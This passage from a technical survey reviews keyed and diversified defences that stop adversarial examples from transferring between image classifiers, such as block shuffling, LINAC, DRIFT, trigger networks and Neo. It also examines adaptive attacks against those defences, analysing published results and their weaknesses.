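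The other three attacks in the set transferred less well from the unkeyed source. APGD-t, which targets each wrong class in turn, had a success rate of 78.2% against the network with shuffled 4 × 4 blocks. FAB-t, which like DeepFool searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, had a rate of 1.4%, but it did no better against the unkeyed ResNet50. From the keyed source, the Square attack did better than APGD-ce against every one of the ten targets in the table except the network with shuffled 4 × 4 blocks. Its success rate never exceeded 18%.

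### Re-encoding the image with a small network

Shuffling and flipping are simple enough for a suitable first layer to undo. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) uses a far more complicated transformation called Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding, or LINAC. LINAC trains a small neural network on each image and gives the classifier some of that network's internal values instead of the pixels.

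The small network Φ takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs a colour. Training adjusts its weights φ so that it reproduces one particular image x as closely as possible, by reducing the total squared error over all pixel positions p:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,x)=\sum_{i,j}\|\Phi_\phi(p_{i,j})-x(p_{i,j})\|_2^2$$

The key is a 64-bit integer that seeds the random number generator, which sets the small network's starting weights and the order in which it trains on the pixels. Training stops after a fixed number of passes, so the copy is approximate. The device then feeds every pixel's coordinates through the network again and records the activations of a middle layer. If that layer has H units, each pixel now has H numbers instead of three colour values. These numbers form an image of the same height and width, which an ordinary convolutional network can learn to classify.

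Every image starts from the same weights and uses the same pixel order. Rusu and colleagues say this makes the method possible. With a new random start each time, the same picture could produce quite different activations, and the classifier would have no stable pattern to learn. A different key gives a different starting point and so, in effect, a different code for the same picture.

Every pixel of the image influences the weights of the small network, and through them the code for every other pixel. Rearranging the classifier's weights can't cancel such a transformation, so the identity for shuffled blocks doesn't apply. An attacker who has stolen the classifier's weights but lacks the key can't compute the classifier's output for any image, because he can't produce the required input. The defence needs a short training run for every image, which is a lot of computation for a cheap camera.

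Rusu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything except the 64-bit key. They report that LINAC hindered several common attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with perturbations of up to 8/255 in l∞ norm and 0.5 in l2 norm. It also hindered some transfer attacks and some adaptive attacks, including their own new one, which defeated an earlier keyed defence. They tested a single defended classifier and state that they don't claim it is robust. A small perturbation that would fool it may well exist, and the key only makes that perturbation hard to find. This could be enough to prevent transfer between cameras, provided that an attacker can't easily find the perturbation on a surrogate with another key or with none.

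## Is it better to train networks to differ on purpose?

The keys described so far change a network or its input at random. Nothing in the training checks whether two keyed networks' gradients point in different directions, and the results for Sitatapatra and for shuffled blocks suggest that they often don't. A designer can instead train the networks to differ in this way, or build the difference into each copy directly.

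Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, directly train a set of networks to have as little transfer between them as possible. They then deploy one at a time, chosen at random, so that an attacker with access to one gains little against the rest. On CIFAR-10, they report much less transfer than in a baseline that trains an ensemble for diversity. The scheme has no separate key and relies on the attacker not having the other networks' weights.

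### Filters trained to separate the gradients

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, leave the classifier unchanged and train four small filters to put in front of it. Each filter passes the image through two convolutional layers and adds the result to the original. For every input, the device picks one of the four filters at random. The researchers measure how far two filters agree by the squared cosine between the gradients of the loss through each of them:

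$$\Gamma_{ij}=\left(\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}\right)^2$$

The training has four goals, each with its own term in the loss.

1. The classifier must still recognise clean images through every filter.
2. The filters must respond differently to small changes. The training picks a random direction in a filter's output and traces it back to the input direction that affects it most. It does the same for a second filter and penalises the squared cosine between the two results.
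3. The class scores must respond differently too. The training takes a random weighted sum of the scores, computes its gradient at the input through each filter, and again penalises the squared cosine. This comparison includes the path with no filter.
4. Every filter must resist PGD examples built on the plain classifier.

Guesmi and Shafique argue that the success rate of a transferred attack has an upper limit proportional to Γ, but this claim looks too strong. Their proof sketch starts from the same first-order step as the earlier transfer formula, in which damage is proportional to the cosine, not its square. At a cosine of 0.1, a transferred step still does a tenth of the damage of a direct one, while Γ is only 0.01. Lowering the cosine should help, but by less than they claim.

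DRIFT has no secret, and its designers also test it against an attacker who knows the filters and averages over the random choice. But a vendor could give each camera just one of the filters and keep the others from the attacker. The cross-filter test measures that case by building PGD examples (ε = 4/255, 40 steps) through one filter and trying them on each of the others, which gives twelve pairs for each classifier. The first two classifiers in the table are convolutional and the other two are vision transformers, all tested on ImageNet.

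| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Target accuracy, lowest pair | Average of 12 pairs | Highest pair | Attack built on the plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50 | 84.66% | 57.67% | 60.19% | 65.61% | 76.19% |
| Inception-v3 | 80.96% | 42.50% | 53.68% | 64.17% | 76.83% |
| DeiT-S | 82.42% | 43.92% | 57.22% | 67.20% | 76.67% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.48% | 70.95% | 74.17% | 77.30% | 74.66% |

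An attack made with another filter lowers accuracy by 24 to 27 percentage points on average for the first three classifiers, but by only about 6 for ViT-B/16. Against those first three, an attacker who owns a camera with a different filter does better than one who has only the plain classifier. With shuffled blocks, the attacker who had only the plain classifier did better. The fourth training goal probably explains this difference, since it protects every filter against attacks made on the plain classifier.

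The table has no figures for attacks tested on the filter they were built on, so it can't show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the separation and how much from the filters being harder to fool in general. An experiment that leaves out parts of the training gives some indirect evidence that the separation has an effect. An attack that averages gradients over the filters cut the accuracy of ResNet-v2 to 3.70% without the two separation goals, but only to 53.78% with them. But the experiment doesn't measure transfer from one filter to another, and there is no cross-filter table for filters trained without separation.

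Two details make me trust the numbers less. All twelve ResNet-v2 results are multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test on 189 images and a standard error of about 3.6 points. Also, when the cross-filter results are averaged, which the paper doesn't do, three of the four averages (60.19%, 53.68% and 57.22%) match to the second decimal place the figures it reports for a different experiment, an attack on the whole device with approximate gradients. The fourth, for ViT-B/16, differs by exactly ten points. This is very unlikely to be chance. The figures reported for that attack may be averages of the cross-filter results, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

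### A network that works only with a trigger

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, train a network f to classify an image only after the device has added a fixed pattern τ, the trigger. Without the trigger, the network should give every class the same probability. Each training step uses every image in both forms:

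$$L = L_{ce}\big(f(x+\tau),\,y\big) + L_{KL}\big(f(x),\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, and the second measures how far the network's output on the plain image is from equal probability for every class. In use, the device adds the trigger to every input, so it works like an ordinary classifier for its owner.

In the simpler version, the designer generates the trigger once, randomly moving each pixel value up or down by ε_t. In the other version, training also adjusts the trigger. After each of the first 60% of epochs, it changes the trigger slightly in the direction that lowers the classification loss.

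The reasoning behind the defence is that the loss is near zero at x + τ and about ln C at x, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, ln C is 2.30. On average, then, the loss climbs fast along −τ, a direction that an attack built on another network has no reason to follow. Treating the loss as a straight slope, Yu and colleagues derive that a perturbation of size ε raises the average loss by at most

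$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_t}\ln C$$

For ε = 8/255 and a trigger of 64/255, the limit is 2.30/8, or 0.29, which corresponds to a 75% probability for the right class. But the derivation averages the gradients over all images and then applies a single perturbation to the average, so the limit covers only perturbations that are the same for every image. An attacker computes a new perturbation for each image, and the slope for one image can be far steeper than the average.

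The experiments are more informative. Yu and colleagues built attacks on five network designs, tested them on the same five, and averaged the results. The table shows the target networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Adversarial training, the usual defence without a secret, trains the network on adversarial examples. L2T, a recent attack, searches for the image transformations that make its examples transfer best.

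| Attack and surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained | Fixed trigger | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.25% | 83.31% | 92.07% | 91.93% |
| PGD, ordinary surrogate | 11.29% | 82.19% | 74.67% | 85.49% |
| L2T, ordinary surrogate | 16.38% | 81.05% | 65.17% | 77.33% |
| PGD, surrogate trained like the target | 13.89% | 61.88% | 65.01% | 59.56% |

The fixed trigger's size was 64/255 in the first three rows and 16/255 in the last, but this matters little, since the smaller trigger gave 75.29% accuracy against PGD from an ordinary surrogate. The defence also worked on larger problems. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a learned trigger raised average accuracy over ten attacks to 66%, from about 39% for ordinary networks.

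### Does the trigger work as a key?

Yu and colleagues don't present the trigger as a key, and they designed the defence for an attacker who has only a surrogate. A random trigger would be hard enough to guess. On CIFAR-10 it consists of 3,072 independent choices between up and down. A random guess gets about half of them wrong, so the first-order effects of the guess roughly cancel out.

If the trigger leaks, the attacker can subtract it. The network then receives x + τ − τ, which is the plain image, and classifies it no better than chance. The same perturbation would work on every image, and the attacker would need no gradients, if they may change pixels by at least ε_t. The researchers tested this with a trigger of 8/255. The negated trigger was an effective attack, but flipping the signs of a small share of its values was enough to stop it working, so a partial leak would be much less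 useful to an attacker.

A larger trigger makes a leak less harmful. To cancel a trigger of 64/255 completely, the attacker has to change every pixel value by a quarter of the brightness range, but a limit of 8/255 lets him remove only an eighth of the trigger. If the weights leak too, he can run an ordinary white-box attack, which the defence is not claimed to stop.

It is less clear that different triggers make two networks differ. Adding a constant pattern to the input only changes the constant that each filter in the first layer adds at each position:

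$$W(x+\tau)+b = Wx+(W\tau+b)$$

This argument is not from the paper. It means that a vendor could fold the trigger into the network's constants without changing how the device behaves, so any benefit must come from the unusual training. The last row of the previous table is closest to the case of the two cameras, because the attacker in that row also trains his surrogate with a trigger. Accuracy under PGD falls from 85.49% to 59.56% for learned triggers, which is still far above the 13.89% for ordinary networks. But adversarially trained networks, which have no trigger, reach 61.88% in the same test. Yu and colleagues don't report a comparison between pairs of networks with the same trigger and pairs with different triggers, which would settle whether the trigger acts as a key.

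### Copies with different attractors

A vendor with many buyers may not want to train a network for each of them. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) start from one trained classifier and, without retraining it, give each buyer's copy an extra component generated from a secret seed. The copy adds the component's class scores to the classifier's and normalises the sum.

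In the version that worked best, the seed generates a set of random, image-sized patterns for each class. The component multiplies the image by each pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products to get one number. It then measures how far this number is from the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. The closer the numbers for a class are to grid points, the higher R scores that class.

Suppose the grid has points at 0.25, 0.35 and so on, and one pattern gives 0.32, which is 0.03 from the nearest point. If the pattern has an l2 length of 1, a change to the image of length 0.03 is enough to move the number onto the grid. The scores from R therefore rise and fall steeply over short distances. An attack that searches for the quickest way to a wrong class follows these slopes, which is why Zhang and colleagues call their targets attractors. Another buyer's copy has different patterns, so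 the same change should have little effect on it.

The seed is a true secret key, though the vendor can delete it after making the copy. The assumed attacker is weaker than the man with the home camera. This attacker may know the method, but special hardware or a remote server hides the weights, so he can only send images to his own copy and see the predicted class. He doesn't have the training data, and he gets at most a few tries on the victim's copy.

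Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks that need only the predicted class, on VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The table gives the share of examples that fooled the attacker's copy and also fooled the victim's. The researchers made ten copies of each kind and averaged over all pairs, so the figures are much more reliable than results from a single pair.

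| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10: Boundary | CIFAR-10: HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10: GeoDA | GTSRB: Boundary | GTSRB: HopSkipJump | GTSRB: GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed in training only | 5.5% | 5.8% | 27.0% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Same network, different attractors | 3.7% | 2.5% | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| Random seed and different attractors | 3.7% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

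Attractors do better than a new training seed in five of the six columns, and combining the two does at least as well as either alone. The component's design matters a great deal. A simpler version, which uses the plain correlation with one pattern per class, let through 39% to 48% of the CIFAR-10 examples, many more than a new seed did.

But these attacks favour the defence. The Boundary attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network misclassifies and reduces the change while keeping it misclassified, so it finishes just past the decision boundary. Such examples transfer badly even without a defence, as DeepFool's did. Zhang and colleagues didn't test transfer with PGD or another attack that goes further past the boundary.

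They compared the copies' gradients on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The cosine between gradients was mostly close to zero for copies with the better attractors, while for separately trained networks it was still fairly high on average and varied widely. The cosine is misleading here, although in the first-order account a value near zero should nearly stop transfer.

To see why, let m be the gradient from the shared classifier, and let r₁ and r₂ be the gradients from two buyers' components. Assume that all three are at right angles to one another and that r₁ and r₂ are three times as long as m. This calculation is not in the paper, and it ignores the normalisation. The cosine between the two copies' gradients is

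$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+\|r\|^2}=\frac{1}{1+9}=0.1$$

The attractors also make the second copy's gradient √10, or about 3.2, times as long. A step along the first copy's gradient therefore raises the second copy's loss about 0.32 times as much as it would if neither copy had attractors. This gives the second copy some protection, but an attacker can cancel it by making the perturbation three times as large.

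If the attacker can get M without the component, or train something close to it, he can step along m instead. To first order, that raises the loss on every buyer's copy as much as it would if there were no attractors. Zhang and colleagues didn't try such an attack.

### Replacing a network after a leak

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, consider an attacker who has broken into a server and stolen the network's weights. Their system, Neo, replaces the stolen version with a new one that has to withstand attacks built on the old one. The attacker has full access to the leaked version, knows how Neo works, and holds a tenth of the original training data. He can query the new version but can't see its weights.

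Each version learns the original task plus a set of unrelated images. A generative network produces a group of these images for every class, and the classifier learns to assign each group to its class. One version might learn, for example, to label stop signs as cats. The next version learns other images under the same labels. The owner keeps the choice of extra images secret and offline. Clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.7 points on any of the four data sets (CIFAR-10, skin cancer, faces and ImageNet).

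Training the versions differently did little to prevent transfer. Across the four data sets and three attacks (PGD, C&W and EAD, a variant of C&W), the adversarial examples succeeded 97.2% of the time on the leaked version and 86.6% of the time on its replacement. These were targeted attacks, which count as successful only if the network gives the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted.

Neo's protection comes from a filter that compares the two versions. The filter finds the class that the new version predicts, then computes how much larger the loss for that class is on the new version than on the leaked one. The difference is close to zero for clean images. It is large for an adversarial example, which has an unusually low loss on the leaked version. If the leaked version gives the wrong class a probability of 99.9% and the new one gives it 30%, the losses are 0.001 and 1.204, a difference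 of about 1.2. On CIFAR-10, the difference for clean images stayed below 0.5.

With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, the filter caught at least 99.3% of the adversarial examples on every data set. At 1%, it caught at least 98.9%. This is much better than Sitatapatra's detector did on small perturbations, but a defender using Neo has the advantage of knowing which network the attack came from. A vendor could protect the bank's camera in the same way by putting a copy of the home camera's network inside it. The protection weakens as the attacker collects and combines more versions.

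Shan and colleagues also tested networks trained to resist attacks built on each other, without a filter. They counted a network as recovered if targeted attacks built on all the leaked versions succeeded at most 20% of the time. Abdelnabi and Fritz's method, which trains each network on FGSM examples built on the others, allowed recovery from an average of 1.4 to 1.7 leaks on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, but only 0.2 to 0.7 on ImageNet. TRS, which trains networks to have dissimilar gradients and smooth losses, averaged fewer than one on every data set. Training against transfer can therefore protect small networks after one leak, which Neo's versions could not do without their filter, but this protection didn't carry over to ImageNet.

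### Random and trained differences compared

Two of these papers test the same attack on both networks that differ by chance and networks made to differ on purpose. The others don't test networks that differ by chance. In the table, the rates from Zhang and colleagues are shares of adversarial examples that succeeded, while those from Yu and colleagues and from Guesmi and Shafique are error rates, which include the mistakes a network makes on clean images.

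| Measured by | Data and attack | Differ by chance | Made to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Boundary | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, GeoDA | 27.0% | 9.2% |
| Yu and colleagues, fixed trigger | CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 | 86.1% | 35.0% |
| Guesmi and Shafique | ImageNet, PGD at 4/255 | not measured | 26–46% |
| Shan and colleagues, without the filter | Four data sets, three targeted attacks | not measured | 86.6% |

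The figures in the last column are not directly comparable. The DRIFT filters were tested with half the perturbation used on the trigger networks, and on larger images. Neo's 86.6% is worse than it looks beside the others, because the attacks on it had to produce one particular wrong answer, and such attacks transfer less easily.

Comparisons within each row are fairer, and in both papers that allow one, the networks trained to differ did better than ordinary networks. The gain from attractors has only been shown for attacks that stop near the decision boundary. The gain from triggers holds under PGD, and the baseline is believable because the 86.1% for ordinary networks is close to the 90% that Ravikumar and colleagues found. But adversarial training had an error rate of 38.1% in the same test without making the networks differ on purpose, so much of the trigger's benefit may come from making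 each network harder to fool.

Shuffling blocks with different random keys still gives one of the lowest transfer rates, 5%, but an attacker can defeat this kind of key with an unkeyed surrogate. DRIFT and the trigger networks resist attacks built on ordinary networks well, and most attacks that succeed against them come from surrogates trained the same way. Resistance to ordinary surrogates is more useful to a vendor whose design and training data are public, since anyone can train such a surrogate.

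## What can an attacker do who knows the scheme?

Most of the attacks described so far were standard ones that ignored the key. An attacker who knows how a defence works can design an attack around it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Its chance of success depends on what else he has or can do. He may own one device with a different key, train surrogates with his own keys, collect several devices, or obtain the target's weights.

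### One other keyed device

Sitatapatra's main experiment covers an attacker who has one home camera and uses it to craft adversarial samples against a bank's camera with a different key. The attacks it tests date from 2014 to 2017, and none of them uses knowledge of how the guard and the detector work. A better-informed attacker might look for perturbations that also keep his own camera's activations within their permitted range, in the hope that they won't trigger the detector in the bank's camera either. Shumailov and colleagues report no such test.

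Attacks built on a single network have also become much stronger since 2019. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) combine gradients from many copies of the image, each warped as if the camera stood at a different angle. They built attacks on a ResNet-50 and tested them on ConViT, a network of a very different design. An iterated form of FGSM with momentum succeeded 13.7% of the time, and adding the warped copies raised this to 49.3%.

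They attribute the gain to less overfitting. An ordinary attack fits its perturbation to the source network's quirks, while a perturbation that has to work on many warped copies of the image depends on them less. The differences that a key creates may well be such quirks, so tests with older attacks probably overstate how well a key prevents transfer. The trigger networks of Yu and colleagues likewise lost more accuracy under L2T, which also transforms the image, than under PGD.

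### Surrogates with the attacker's own keys

An attacker who knows the architecture, the training data and the algorithm can train their own keyed networks as surrogates. AprilPyone and Kiya tried this against block shuffling, and the attack succeeded on only 5% of images. Rusu and colleagues tested it more thoroughly on LINAC, their defence that re-encodes each image. They trained ten surrogates, each with a different key, and compared them with other sources of adversarial examples that need no key. The targets were large convolutional networks, and the perturbations went up to 8/255.

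The table gives the target's accuracy. An image counts as correct only if the target withstood every attack from every source in that row.

| Attack built on | LINAC target | Target with shuffled 4 × 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93% | 97% |
| One ordinary network | 81.91% | 60.65% |
| One LINAC network, attacker's key | about 82% | not tested |
| Ten LINAC networks, attacker's keys | 75.64% | not tested |
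| Ten networks trained on LINAC's approximate copies of the images | 51.17% | not tested |
| One adversarially trained network (l∞) | 54.97% | 30.61% |
| One adversarially trained network (l2) | 39.20% | 21.17% |
| All 23 networks for LINAC | 37.04% | – |

Knowing the scheme helped the attacker little. A surrogate with the attacker's own LINAC key worked no better than an ordinary network, and attacks using ten of them did far less damage than attacks using one adversarially trained network. Rusu and colleagues took that network from earlier published work, so the attacker didn't need to train it. It may have worked better because a network trained to resist small perturbations has to rely on features that most classifiers share, so inputs that fool it are likely to fool other networks, keyed or not.

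Tanaka and colleagues had tested shuffled blocks against an unkeyed source only on enlarged images. The right-hand column also gives the result at the original size, where such a source lowers accuracy by about 36 percentage points. This drop is much smaller than theirs but far larger than the one AprilPyone and Kiya measured with a keyed surrogate.

These figures come from a harsh test of the defence, because the attacker gets several attempts at each image and needs only one to work. A real attacker may get only one attempt. But the extra attempts aren't the main reason accuracy fell. PGD alone, run on the l2-trained network, left the LINAC target with 44% accuracy and the shuffled one with 31%.

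With perturbations of l2 size 0.5, LINAC kept 68.41% accuracy against all 23 networks. Rusu and colleagues take this as a sign that LINAC hinders l2 attacks more than l∞ ones. But the l∞ limit of 8/255 allows larger perturbations. Changing every pixel value by that amount gives an l2 size of 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit, and this alone could explain the difference.

### Several keyed devices

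An attacker with several cameras can build one perturbation that works on all of them, which should favour whatever the networks have in common over the effects of any one key. The first-order account of transfer shows how much this could help. The calculation is not from any of these papers. Suppose that the gradients of any two keyed networks have the same length and a cosine of c. If the attacker averages the gradients of k networks, the cosine between that average and the gradient of a new target is

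$$\cos\theta_k = c\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,c}}$$

For c = 0.1, one device gives a cosine of 0.10, four give 0.18 and ten give 0.23. The cosine can't exceed √c, or 0.32, however many devices the attacker buys. In the earlier worked example, a step with a cosine of 0.1 left the right class with a probability of 67%. With ten devices, a step of the same size would lower it to 45%, so another class might become more probable and the key might fail to protect the network.

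Shumailov and colleagues attacked each keyed network from one source at a time, so their experiments don't test this. Rusu and colleagues' ten surrogates are a partial substitute for ten devices. Using ten surrogates instead of one lowered LINAC's accuracy from about 82% to 76%. With surrogates trained on approximate copies, it fell from 62–65% to 51%. However, Rusu and colleagues counted separate attempts from each surrogate and didn't build one perturbation on all ten together.

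Attacks on unkeyed networks now routinely combine many source networks. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pick four networks at random from 20 publicly available convolutional networks for each step of the attack. This takes no more computing per step than using the same four throughout. They measure success on eight targets with perturbations of up to 16 brightness steps, twice the limit in most tests of keyed networks.

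| Surrogates used | Average over eight targets | ResNet-v2-152 | Network with randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 4 in every step | 72.6% | 91.2% | 59.6% |
| A random 4 of 20 in each step | 88.4% | 97.4% | 76.4% |
| All 20 in every step | 93.2% | 98.9% | 82.9% |

Yang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the surrogates' gradients. In one experiment with four surrogates, it averaged only 0.0055, yet the combined attack fooled four defended targets 35% of the time. The paper doesn't give the cosines between a surrogate and a target, but the result is still another reason, after Zhang and colleagues' attractors, not to judge a key by the cosine alone.

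None of the four defended targets in that study has a key. They use adversarial training, a denoiser or randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the image. The defences that Liang and colleagues survey don't have keys either, so neither paper offers evidence on how the newest attacks perform against keyed convolutional networks. Of the keyed networks discussed so far, LINAC's has been tested against the most sources, 23, but those attacks used the older method of one source at a time. The published tests of Sitatapatra use only one source and the attacks of 2017.

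### The target's weights without its key

A thief who copies the bank's network without the key has all the weights but can't run them properly. AprilPyone and Kiya designed several adaptive attacks for this case. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 with 4 × 4 blocks.

| What the attacker tries | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random keys, tested on one image | 3.80% | 3.50% | 1.70% |
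| Random keys, tested on a batch of images | 4.45% | 3.82% | 1.23% |
| A key improved step by step | 3.70% | 77.76% | 3.27% |
| Attack on the scrambled image, unscrambled with that key | 3.87% | 78.22% | not reported |
| Gradients added up over 30 keys | 1.70% | 1.58% | 5.24% |

Adding up gradients over many keys is poorly suited to attacking this defence, because the target's key never changes and gradients computed with wrong keys give the attacker little information, however many he adds up. The method is standard against defences that draw new random values for every image.

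The step-by-step search changes a guessed key slightly and keeps the change if the network becomes more accurate. For bit flipping, it worked on more than three quarters of images, although there are about 3 × 10¹³ possible keys. A random guess gets about half of the positions right, and each correction makes the network a little more accurate, so the search gets feedback at every step. A random permutation of 48 values puts only one value in the right place on average, so a search for a shuffling key may have no useful starting point.

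AprilPyone and Kiya write that the attack on scrambled images still has a very low success rate for both shuffling and flipping, but their table lists 78.22% for flipping. They also argue that a recovered key doesn't generalise, since each key belongs to one network. This is a fair point for cameras with individual keys.

The FFX result may be due more to the way the defence was tested than to the defence itself. FFX needs a password as well as a key, and the researchers say that the attacker can assume any password. But a different password should produce a different lookup table, so an attacker who found the right positions would still feed wrong values into the network. The password then acts as a second key, which the search didn't try to find.

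Rusu and colleagues used another attack, which they call parametric bypass approximation. Instead of looking for the key, the attacker puts a small trainable layer in place of the secret transformation. He keeps the stolen weights fixed and trains the layer until the whole network classifies ordinary training images correctly. He can then compute gradients through the substitute, use them to make adversarial examples, and try those on the real target.

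This attack broke block shuffling, cutting the target's accuracy from 97% to 0% both under perturbations of 8/255 and with an l2 limit of 0.5. Shuffling is a linear operation on each block, so a single linear layer can imitate it exactly. Training can approach the right answer gradually, whereas the step-by-step search could only swap whole positions. AprilPyone and Kiya's 3.70% and Rusu and colleagues' 100% thus come from attackers with the same knowledge, and the lower figure reflects a poor search.

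LINAC was more resistant. With one convolutional layer as the substitute, the stolen network reached 95.35% accuracy on clean images, compared with 93.08% with the real key, so a thief can use the network without learning the key. The substitute matched the real key less well for building attacks. Adversarial examples built with it lowered the target's accuracy to 35.32% at 8/255 and to 61.23% at an l2 size of 0.5, slightly lower than with all 23 source networks together. Rusu and colleagues suggest that LINAC's decision boundaries are more complicated than those of the network with the substitute layer.

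The method is meant for hidden modules inside a network as well as for input transformations. Sitatapatra's guard looks like an easy target because it hides one constant per channel, and an attacker could fit those constants in the same way. Nobody seems to have reported trying this.

### How gradients can mislead

A defence can make the attacker's gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a camera rounds each of the 256 brightness values to one of 16 levels, spaced 17 apart. A tiny change in a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD cannot tell which way to change the image. The network would appear perfectly robust in such a test. But changing a pixel's brightness by 8 moves it to a different level about 8 times in 17, so the network may be as easy to fool as before. The attacker can often recover a useful gradient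 by computing it as if the rounding did nothing.

Keyed defences can also look stronger than they are when an attack uses an accurate gradient computed with the wrong key. This is why shuffling blocks looked strong in AprilPyone and Kiya's tests but gave no protection against Rusu and colleagues' substitute layer.

A common warning sign of poor gradients is that an attack without gradients does better than one with them. Across ten LINAC surrogates with the attacker's keys, PGD left the target with 87% accuracy, while the Square attack, which searches by trial and error, left it with 76%. With the l2-trained source, PGD did more damage than Square, as expected when the gradients are good. The keyed surrogates were probably poor sources because an attacker couldn't get useful gradients from them, and not only because their boundaries differed from the target's.

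This casts doubt on Sitatapatra's check with estimated gradients. The check shows that the software computed the slope correctly, but not whether the slope at the image is a good guide to the loss further away. If the loss is very uneven, the correct slope points the attacker in the wrong direction.

The keyed ResNet18 shows some sign of this. The key made the source more resistant to one-step FGSM, but PGD still fooled it over 90% of the time. A trial-and-error attack such as Square, or an attack built on an adversarially trained network, would be a better check.

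### Keeping part of the network secret as well

MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, accept that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier block-wise defence. They keep the shuffled blocks but hide more of the network. They start from a public ConvMixer, whose first layer turns each image patch into a list of numbers called a patch embedding. For each secret key, they retrain only this layer and the final classifying layer on shuffled images. The device holds up to five such pairs of layers and picks one at random for each image.

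The attacker may know the method, the training data and the public middle of the network, but not the keys or the retrained layers. This assumption rules out the substitute-layer attack, which needs the target's weights. Since the blocks and the patches are the same size, the first layer could undo any shuffle exactly. The hidden weights may therefore protect the network more than the key does.

The researchers tested the design on ImageNet with AutoAttack and perturbations of 4/255.

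| Network | No attack | Attack built on the public network | Attack built with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer without a key | 80.15% | 0.00% | – |
| ConvMixer, one secret pair of layers | 71.98% | 64.74% | 70.65% |
| ConvMixer, five secret pairs | 71.55% | 64.74% | 70.05% |
| Earlier block-wise defence, ResNet50 | 75.69% | 66.95% | 10.06% |

The earlier defence fell to 10% against an attacker with a guessed key, but the comparison is uneven because each defence was tested under its own assumptions, and the earlier one was tested against an attacker who has the weights. Five secret pairs were no better than one in these tests. The tests also didn't include a ConvMixer with the same two layers retrained without a key, which would show what the shuffling adds.

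AutoAttack may be too weak a test of transfer. When Rusu and colleagues built AutoAttack examples on a single keyed surrogate, the LINAC target kept 93% accuracy, the same as with no attack, while Square alone reduced it to 83%. AutoAttack tests whether a given network can be fooled, so it stops working on an image once that image fools the surrogate. An attack designed to transfer might reduce the 70% in the right-hand column.

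In a further test, MaungMaung and colleagues let the attacker prepare several pairs of layers with his own keys and average over them. The attack succeeded on 8.46% of images with one pair, 10.93% with three and 14.77% with five. They consider these rates low, but the rate was still rising at five pairs, and an attacker can make more with little computation, since each pair takes one pass through the training images. They call for more adaptive testing.

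Iijima and colleagues deal with an attacker who can query the target. A working device applies the right key to every image it receives, so an attacker who sees its outputs doesn't need the key. AprilPyone and Kiya excluded this case by assuming that the attacker never sees outputs produced with the correct key. That assumption is realistic for a camera in a vault, but not for one that anyone can buy or for an online service.

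The new ensemble averages the outputs of at least three of its four keyed transformers, chosen at random. This raised accuracy under the Square attack, which relies on querying the model, from the fixed ensemble's 1.54% to 76.50%. Square keeps a change to the image if the output moves towards a wrong answer, and random variation in the output makes this hard to judge. Accuracy was 76.29% under AutoAttack as a whole and 98.20% on clean images.

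An attacker can remove much of that variation by sending the same image many times and averaging the answers. Four transformers form only five possible groups of three or more, and the average output over all five equals that of the fixed ensemble, which Square defeated. Iijima and colleagues report no attack of this kind, so the 76% is an upper estimate. It was also measured on transformers and is weak evidence about convolutional networks.

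### Extracting the key, and what a leak costs

All of these attackers lack the key, but one with white-box access to a device may be able to extract it. In *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, Kupek, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) tried this on a then recently published key-based network, using several models and data sets. They report in the abstract that they could extract bits of the secret key "with relatively limited effort", but they don't state there how much of the key they recovered or name the defence.

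It was probably the taboo trap. The University of Innsbruck's *Exploring the difficulty of hiding keys in neural networks* describes a master's thesis project with the same aim, supervised by Pasquini. It lists two references, a general survey of security in machine learning and the taboo trap paper. This strongly suggests the taboo trap but doesn't confirm it.

An attacker could plausibly infer the taboos, because training pushes the activations of ordinary images into the permitted range. Someone who can observe those activations can see roughly where the range ends, and for Sitatapatra's published keys, knowing that range is enough to predict whether an input will trigger the alarm.

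If every camera has its own key, extracting one key gives the attacker little, unless the vendor derived them all from a common secret. The risk is much greater if a whole product family shares one key and one network. Suppose that each camera independently has a one in a thousand chance of reaching somebody who can extract its secrets. A key used in only one camera then has a 0.1% chance of leaking. If 1,000 cameras share a key, the chance that it leaks from at least one of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

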